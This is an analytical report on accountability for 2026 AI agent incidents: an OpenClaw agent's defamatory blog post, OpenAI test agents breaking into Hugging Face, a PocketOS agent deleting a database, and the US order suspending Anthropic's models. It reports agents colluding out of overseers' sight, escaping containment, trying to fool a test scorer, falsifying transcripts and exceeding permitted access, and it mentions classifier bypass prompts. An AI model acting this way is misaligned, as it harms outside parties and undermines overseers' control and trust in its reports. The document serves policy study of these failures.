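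*Agents of Chaos* gives another reason for caution. The OpenClaw agents in that study, which was under way in the same month, seldom used the scheduling features to pursue goals on their own and usually asked their owners what to do. But MJ Rathbun's operator claimed to have told the agent to schedule its own work and stop asking, which could explain the difference. If the published instructions are genuine, Shambaugh's estimate seems reasonable.

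The operator is plainly to blame if they ordered the attack, but they are answerable even if they didn't. Someone who gives an agent a public blog, tells it to deal with people without asking its operator first, and doesn't read what it publishes has taken an obvious risk with other people's reputations. They could have required the agent to get their approval before each post.

### Nobody to sue

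If Shambaugh had sued, he would have had an arguable case. Much of the attack was opinion about his motives, which American defamation law generally protects, but it also contained invented facts. The operator's instructions would have been evidence of carelessness, and in California the operator could not have used the agent's autonomy as a defence. But the liability rules that helped Moffatt and might help other claimants all require an identifiable defendant, and the only name anyone had was the agent's, MJ Rathbun. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign that anyone had tried a legal remedy.

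Shambaugh wrote that finding out whose computer such an agent runs on is in practice "impossible". It probably was for him, but an American court could have ordered companies to disclose what they knew about the anonymous user. GitHub presumably had an email address and connection records, and the companies that supplied the server and the models may have had payment details. An investigator would have had to find out which companies to ask, and a careful operator could have given each of them false details. The search would also have cost far more than a volunteer could expect to recover in damages over one blog post. When the harm is small, that expense can protect an operator almost as well as being untraceable.

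The operator came forward but stayed anonymous. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. Accountability was incomplete by Bovens's definition: although the operator had explained their conduct and the public had judged it, the operator faced little risk of any consequence beyond criticism that couldn't be tied to their name.

### Who could have switched it off

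Several parties had made the attack possible, and each could see or stop a different part of it.

| Party | What it could see | What it could switch off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's authors | Nothing about this agent, since users install the program without registering | Nothing already installed; they could change the defaults in later versions |
| Model providers | The text that passed through their own models | The operator's access to those models |
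| GitHub | The agent's code, comments and blog | The account and the blog, but not the agent itself |
| Server company | Its customer's account, though probably not the agent's messages | The server |
| Matplotlib's maintainers | The agent's public activity | Its access to their own project |
| Operator | Everything the agent wrote and stored | The whole agent |

Shambaugh is right that no central company could shut down OpenClaw agents. Nguyen and colleagues add that OpenClaw's developers released it under the MIT licence, which disclaims liability and lets people keep using the program even if the developers later object. But this agent depended on outside services. GitHub hosted its account and its blog, so suspending the account would have taken down the attack and ended the agent's contributions there, though it could have carried on elsewhere. If one model provider had cut it off, the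 operator could have switched to another or run an open model on their own machine, where no provider could intervene.

The operator could have taken away the agent's blog, made it wait for approval or turned it off, despite the claim in a comment from the agent's account that an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the agent stopped. The operator deleted its virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), and a notice on its GitHub profile stated that it would "cease all activity indefinitely".

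Deleting the machine may also have destroyed the best evidence of who wrote the attack, including the earlier versions of SOUL.md that Shambaugh had asked to see. He had asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record, but that record showed only what the agent had done on GitHub. Nobody set conditions for restarting the agent. The operator could create another agent under a new name, and anyone can copy the personality file.

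### Whether accountability was impossible

Nguyen and colleagues use OpenClaw to illustrate their argument that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort", because nobody in them can answer for what happens. They call this constitutive unaccountability. Earlier research mostly treated such failures as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove.

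They based their framework on 15 papers, chosen after a database search that returned 472 results, and on 27 interviews with AI professionals they had conducted for a broader project. Thirteen of the interviewees had technical backgrounds, seven had legal ones, and seven studied AI's social effects. From this material they identified 20 conditions that undermine accountability and turned each into a question. One question is whether a specific person in the organisation is accountable for bad outcomes, and another is whether human oversight can keep up with the system's speed.

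They then answered the questions for OpenClaw, using its documentation, Shambaugh's account and an independent security analysis, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. They found no evidence of the other three: people deferring to the system's judgement, claims that AI is too complex to govern, and commercial pressure that pushes accountability aside. They acknowledge that OpenClaw is an extreme case and that their three public sources could have missed something.

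The figure of 17 is less serious than it sounds, because almost any AI system would fail some of the questions, such as whether it is a legal person, whether it has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can understand or learn from consequences. Air Canada's chatbot would have failed all three, but the tribunal still ordered the airline to pay.

Nguyen and colleagues give a doubtful answer to another of the framework's questions, whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene. They say no, because OpenClaw has no central kill switch. That is true of OpenClaw's developers, but the operator, who was most clearly responsible for MJ Rathbun, had complete power to stop it.

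The word "impossible" also needs qualifying, because Nguyen and colleagues place their conditions on a continuum. Organisations can remove some of them with existing measures, such as deciding which person is responsible. Removing most of the others would require new rules or different incentives, which is possible but contested. No arrangement could remove the conditions at the far end, because an AI system cannot experience punishment or remorse. Even there, the researchers accept that the law could make humans liable regardless of fault, or restrict the system's use.

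So "regardless of effort" means regardless of any effort that leaves the arrangement as it is. Read that way, the claim is close to true by definition, because if nobody able to answer is available and nothing changes that, nobody will answer. The framework is more useful for working out what would have to change. In the matplotlib case, the change needed was quite small. The operator existed, controlled the agent and could explain most of what they had done, so Shambaugh needed only a way to find them.

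### When an agent obeys strangers

Finding an agent's owner does not always identify the person who caused the harm. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave in a closed laboratory setting. When people other than their owners made requests that didn't look openly harmful, the agents carried out most of them, and sometimes handed over private emails. One agent disabled its owner's email program to protect a secret a stranger had told it. The agents refused some requests, including one to forge the sender of an email. The researchers were looking for examples of failure, so the study does not show how often failures occur.

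Shapira and colleagues ask, but do not decide, who was at fault for the disabled email program. The stranger requested it, the owner had not restricted who could give the agent orders, OpenClaw's developers had let the agent run almost any command, and the model's provider had trained a model that gave in to pressure. Fault is even harder to assign when an agent has no known owner, because an investigator cannot get the logs that might show who gave the order.

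### Number plates for agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process called identity binding, in which someone verifies the identity of a person or company and then links it to an AI agent or its actions. The agent would carry a unique identifier, protected by cryptography against forgery. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and disclose it only when necessary, for example for a lawsuit, much as a car's number plate lets the police find its owner without showing the name to everyone on the road. If one agent started others, the identifier could also connect them to the first.

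Such a system can't rely on what agents write about themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical break-in where the logs show an agent that identified itself as a version of Claude, and warns against assuming that Anthropic, Claude's developer, was behind it. MJ Rathbun's statements were also unreliable. A comment from its account said that it had been deployed by "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which was the agent's own name. Shambaugh asked anyone who claimed to be the operator to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the person controlled the agent but would not reveal who they were. Identity binding would add the link to a legal name.

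A company that runs agents for its customers can attach identifiers itself, because the agents' output passes through its systems. This does not work for OpenClaw. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Visibility into AI Agents* that people can download an agent and run it without going through such a company, and an operator could remove the code that attaches the identifier. The services that agents use would have to require identifiers instead. GitHub, for instance, could refuse contributions from agents without one.

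GitHub would then have to tell agents apart from people, which is hard for a service that both use. An operator who wanted to stay hidden could register the agent as an ordinary user. GitHub could prevent that only by verifying everybody, including human programmers who contribute under pseudonyms. That would be a serious drawback for open-source software, which depends on strangers being able to offer help easily. Verification might also fail to stop a determined operator, who could borrow or steal a verified account.

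Identifying agents also puts privacy at risk. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that a leak of identity records could endanger people, and that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. Attackers could also use identifiers to find valuable agents and trick them. If an agent handles much of a person's work and shopping, records of its actions would reveal much of that person's life, and a government or company could use them for surveillance. *Visibility into AI Agents* therefore recommends collecting more information only where the risk is higher.

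Some newer proposals try to reduce these drawbacks. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours identifiers that users can generate cryptographically without a central provider. This suits open-source projects, because no company could refuse to issue one. But by itself such an identifier shows only that the same agent acted on two occasions, and a banned operator could generate another. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity system in China that verifies each person once and then links each of their agents to them in a separate step. The system aims to keep operators anonymous to the platforms and people their agents deal with, while making them answerable. How well that protects a critic of the government depends on who can undo the anonymity. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to know whether agent identifiers would work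 at scale.

The case for mandatory identification is strongest for agents that move money, since banks already have to check who their customers are. For volunteer software projects, it may be enough to require a working contact address for someone who can switch the agent off, even if that person stays anonymous. Shambaugh could then have asked the operator to stop the agent on the first day. A verified name would be more useful after an attack, because GitHub could ban the operator rather than an account that takes a few minutes to replace.

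## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion but could not tell who was behind it. It took another week to establish that the agents were OpenAI's. Unlike MJ Rathbun's operator, who had chosen to stay hidden, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible.

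### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company runs such tests to find out how dangerous a model could be and what safeguards it needs. For this test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, because they would have hidden what the models could do.

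At OpenAI's invitation, METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Agents left their test environment and reached the public internet, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use with its normal safeguards on.

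Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's tests, no model had solved 198 of them. An agent given an impossible task had no honest way to succeed, but it could have a budget large enough to keep trying for days. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

Accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's own investigation indicated the agents were after the answers to the test, and OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' messages and written reasoning, found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but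 they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. They thought Hugging Face might hold clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not running any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

The second account rests on better evidence, but its three investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. That was one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigation may therefore describe the agents' motives too charitably.

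skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's report, which puts the agents inside its systems for about two and a half days and reconstructs some 17,600 of their actions. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, copied four private code repositories and got into five customer datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). This restraint limited the damage, but Hugging Face still had to replace stolen credentials and work out what an unknown intruder had seen.

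### A week to find the owner

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to agents taking ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service. OpenAI discovers that someone has taken administrator control of it, and takes it offline |
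| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intruder reached any OpenAI data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own infrastructure leads it to start halting the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link and informs Hugging Face |
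| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in partly by luck. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its intruder (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server, but that wasn't enough to identify the attacker. Perez puts the delay at four days, which is right if counted from Hugging Face's announcement, but it was seven days from when Hugging Face cut the agents off.

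Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but could not switch them off. One agent that was still running blamed its failed requests on an overloaded service and decided to wait for the service to recover. Many others had already stopped running early on 12 July, including every leading coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers suspect that an outside process ended these runs, but they could not identify it. OpenAI continued testing, and on 19 July agents gained control of parts of the company's infrastructure. This set off the alert that led OpenAI to halt the tests. OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any point in July, but until then the people with the power to do so did not know how serious the problem was.

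OpenAI first restarted testing within two days of the discovery on 5 July, after closing the weaknesses it had found. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were cooperating, so they approved a repair to the service without addressing the behaviour that had broken it.

OpenAI became much stricter after 20 July. It shut down the prototype and closely related models, restricted access to their weights and stopped training them. It now decides on each restart separately, and any restarted model runs with restricted network access and extra monitoring. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that the company would also slow its development of new models while it overhauled its research systems.

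OpenAI now also expects staff to pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. On 27 June the run had continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The company also plans to specify who may pause a system and who may approve restarting it, which suggests this was unclear before.

### What people decided

Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or told 700 agents to attack it. The agents recruited one another, shared what they found and gave out assignments. While one agent was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on their shared board. When the attack began, more than 90% of the agents that had been on the board for some hours joined in.

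People did decide to give the agents a hacking test and to remove the filters. Removing the filters is defensible, since a test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to do it. But protecting everyone else then depended mostly on containment, and the agents had broken through parts of that containment before. The decisions to let the run continue on 27 June and to resume on 7 July are harder to defend, because by then staff had seen agents attack the systems around them.

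OpenAI also gave the agents a plainer harness and instructions than its customers get. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that its commercial coding harness and instructions could cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of the original rate. If that figure is right, the attack depended heavily on a setup that people chose, even though the models were capable of it.

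Training is harder to classify, because people design it without choosing everything a model learns. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded it for a correct answer. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had become more common during the training that produced the prototype. No one had decided to teach the model to break into things, but OpenAI ran the process that rewarded the model for doing so.

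### Whether the agents "went rogue"

DeBardeleben thinks the system kept pursuing its objective after the barriers around it had failed. Saying that the model "went rogue" suggests that it broke away from the people in charge and that the remedy is a better-behaved model, which he thinks puts accountability in the wrong place. In his view, we should ask how a high score on a test came to give software power over another company's servers.

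Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), takes a similar position. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when a tool carries out someone's instruction, people do not wonder how to deal with the tool. According to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), he added that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed it doing what someone had told it to do. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) describes his view that those who build and deploy AI must answer for it.

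The transcripts from OpenAI do not fit that description. OpenAI instructed each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. According to KQED, OpenAI told the models to hack, but not to break into another company. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in anyway. Some also ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. This is also a problem for DeBardeleben's view, because an agent that gives up its own task for the group is no longer simply pursuing the objective OpenAI gave it.

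So the agents did disobey, in the sense that matters for predicting what they might do next. Calling them "rogue" is partly accurate, and OpenAI is right to treat their disobedience partly as a failure of alignment. But this does not excuse the company. Its staff had seen agents disobey in May and June, and a laboratory that tests a dangerous system has to plan for the system not following instructions.

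Brinsa describes a simpler case from April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Despite explicit rules, a coding agent used a credential it had found in an unrelated file to delete the production database in about nine seconds. The agent broke its instructions but used only access that the system allowed. Ferguson's conclusion holds in both cases if it depends on who gave an agent its access, or failed to limit it, rather than on whether the agent followed its instructions.

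His position is also narrower than the slogan. As a commissioner in 2024, Ferguson objected to penalising Rytr, an AI writing service, merely because customers could use it to produce fake reviews. He thought a provider should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the product to break the law. That limit would not help OpenAI much, because it was running the agents itself. Brinsa notes that Ferguson's remarks in Austin are not law, and no court has adopted them.

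### Why hacking law fits badly

Stan (2026) points out in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law would be clear if a person had done what the agents did. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Even its offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional access.

OpenAI's employees intended to run a test, and there is no evidence that any of them intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. An American company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job, but an employee must actually have committed it. The agents came closest to having the required intention, since they wrote down what they meant to do and noted that it was wrong. But the law does not treat them as persons who can commit a crime, or as employees whose crimes count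 as the company's. A prosecutor could argue that staff deliberately ignored what was about to happen. However, by 5 July staff knew only that something had taken over a service on OpenAI's own network, which is much less than knowing that agents would attack someone else's.

Perez notes that in June the White House had ordered prosecutors to prioritize cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". That covers a criminal who uses an agent to rob a bank, but it probably does not cover a company whose agents broke into a system it had not sent them to. Zweifel-Keegan likewise writes in *A view from DC* that consumer protection law extends to what a company's agents do, but criminal hacking law may not.

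Congress could make recklessness about the access itself enough for a conviction. That would cover a company that kept running agents after they had repeatedly broken out. It would also worry honest security researchers, whose automated tools can access the wrong machine by accident. Gervais and Nay propose treating some AI conduct as intentional and attributing it to people, which would apply to OpenAI more directly. In a criminal court, though, that could mean punishing a company for an intention that nobody working there had.

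### What negligence would require

Negligence depends on carelessness and foreseeable harm, not on intent, and in California OpenAI could not defend itself by pointing to the agents' autonomy.

Hugging Face would only need to show that OpenAI could have foreseen that agents which had already reached the internet and seized an internal service might do something similar to an outsider. The three earlier warnings make that hard for OpenAI to deny. OpenAI's best argument is that it had repaired the earlier flaws and the agents used one that nobody knew about, but Hugging Face would not need to show that OpenAI could have predicted the exact route.

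Hugging Face could also point to two precautions that OpenAI did not take, which were stopping the run on 27 June and having software read the agents' written reasoning and raise an alarm. OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. American courts generally do not accept improvements made after an accident as proof of earlier carelessness, but OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents this way before July, which suggests that it could have monitored this run too. It had concentrated on those agents rather than on research runs like this one.

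A claim like this could compensate Hugging Face, but it would not address the wider risk or OpenAI's public statements about its safety, both of which California's attorney general has taken up.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given those practices.

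The main legal claims are that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants it to repay money it obtained improperly, and to pay a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

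The claim that OpenAI misled people looks like the stronger of the two. The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 cases of losing control of agents in tests, but admitted to more than 80 when investigators asked. To prove deception, the state can compare the company's public statements with its internal records, without having to settle what an agent intended or who was responsible for each of its steps. Prosecutors had a similar advantage against Cruise, which admitted filing a false accident report. The gap may have an innocent explanation, for example if OpenAI was still reviewing the other incidents or considered them trivial, and no court has tested the figures yet.

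The nuisance claim is more ambitious. Hugging Face is a single company and suffered limited harm, so Bonta relies on the danger to critical infrastructure and the wider public. A judge would have to accept that running such tests without adequate safeguards is itself an injury to the community. If the judge did, the state could act before anything worse happened, which private lawsuits rarely allow.

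Court orders may matter more than the penalties. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court counted every customer the company had misled.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked with the attorney general's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). What other labs do is relevant to what counts as reasonable care. But if every major lab knew about the problem, it is harder for OpenAI to claim that it could not have foreseen the attack.

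### Disclosure and the company's records

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it learned that its agents were responsible, and it told the public the next day. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was investigating it, so staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI as well as wrong.

In another breach, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Before September, the government could not question OpenAI about the breach or demand that it stop the agent, whatever its legal powers.

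Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its own Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is its report on them. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment, whereas the OpenAI agents tried to fool their scorer. The report is useful because Anthropic admits both the configuration error and the models' bad judgement, but outsiders would need the company's records to check its assessment of itself.

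Some officials have tried to secure such records from OpenAI. In August, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve everything related to the intrusion, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI had "released" the model, although most of the agents ran on a prototype that the company never planned to release. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California served its own subpoena on 30 September, and less than two months later it was able to cite the figure of more than 80 incidents in its complaint.

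METR and Redwood had no such powers. Their investigation covered seven questions agreed with OpenAI and a period ending on 13 July, which excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also excluded whether the company's safeguards and response were adequate, so the investigators could describe what the agents did but not judge the people in charge of them. They could request data but not search for it, and OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They write that OpenAI was forthcoming and removed little that mattered to their conclusions. They also admit that they made some decisions about the report partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

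Even complete access would not have answered every question, because the agents had tampered with some of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 1 in 14 of the transcripts they examined, where an agent had made it look as if it ran one command when it had run another. All the examples they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler tampering. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

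## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US government forced Anthropic to take two models offline that the company considered safe to run.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Fable 5, the public version, was the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each request. Perez notes that the classifiers diverted requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

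Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found prompts that got past the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about them, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. At 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), but Anthropic did not do so.

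At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), whose script was sending Fable 5 a short message every minute, got an error at 9:59 p.m.

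The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### What the two sides disagreed about

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had paused Fable 5 instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

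In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic suspected that no company could make a model completely resistant to such techniques. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified recalling a model, no leading developer could release a new one. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who agreed that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

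Anthropic later disclosed that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. But Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them could do it. This is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration added little danger by itself, but weaker evidence about what might have come next. Officials could reasonably worry that people who had got past the safeguards within days would later get further and reach the hacking abilities that made Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release.

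The government has published no evidence for this worry. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. He told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and that a different part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assesses models, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested both the old safeguards, which officials had demanded it fix, and the new ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

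The bypass may not have been the only concern. An export control fits a worry about who has access to a model better than a worry about a bypass. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and the company then added about 50 more. One of those added was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China, according to Herrera and Nolan, who cite reporting by The Washington Post. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

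The administration was also feuding with Anthropic, which it had labelled a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance at home. Officials said they did not plan similar controls on rival models because none had reached Mythos's level. That could be true, but the government gave no reasons for the order, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a security judgement or a punishment.

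Anthropic said the government should have the power to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In an essay that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power, accompanied by outside assessment of the models and protection against political favouritism.

### Whether using a model is an export

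Three days after the order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the order's legal basis was plausible but the facts were unclear. He distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

The first is the model's weights, which are the clearest case of a controlled technology because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would affect only the company's foreign employees. It might even shut out the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

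The second is the model's output. Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and that information could include instructions for a cyberattack. This might justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not be relied on to block them.

The third is any use of the running model. Rozenshtein doubts that this counts as an export, since export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it.

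The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, covered the models themselves, so the third reading was the important one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the order applied to citizens of every foreign country, including allies, and did not identify any military use. Lutnick also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

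Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that do not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory might copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Against this argument, the Harvard essay compares models to ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

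These arguments suggest that the order exceeded Commerce's powers. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left no order for a judge to set aside.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has fairly regularly sent private letters like this to companies that sell chips to China, but never one this broad. When BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips in November, it used a published rule (BIS, 2026), so Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) can list which countries and data centres the rule covers. In June, other AI companies had no such text to help them work out whether their own models might be next.

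### What the order stopped

Anthropic could withdraw the models within hours because they ran on servers under its control. Only its anonymous operator had that kind of control over MJ Rathbun. But the order left in place the agents that people had built on the two models. Willison received an error message with a suggestion to use an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. An agent whose harness allowed a change of model could have carried on with its task, so an order like this would be a poor way to stop a particular harmful agent.

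Although the order barred only foreigners, Americans also lost access because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. Organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost access for two weeks, which may have left some of those flaws unfixed for longer.

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. Anthropic knew which organisations used Mythos 5, so the government could approve them by name, whereas Fable 5 was open to the public. Both the company and the government controlled who could use the model. DeBardeleben observes that neither treated a good report on its alignment as sufficient.

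Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice" and gave no terms for restarting, whereas California had given Cruise a list of steps to complete. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked him what would persuade the department to lift the order, who would decide, and whether other models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

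Anthropic and the government instead worked out the terms in private. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for government research. In the letter that partly restored Mythos 5, Lutnick still reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

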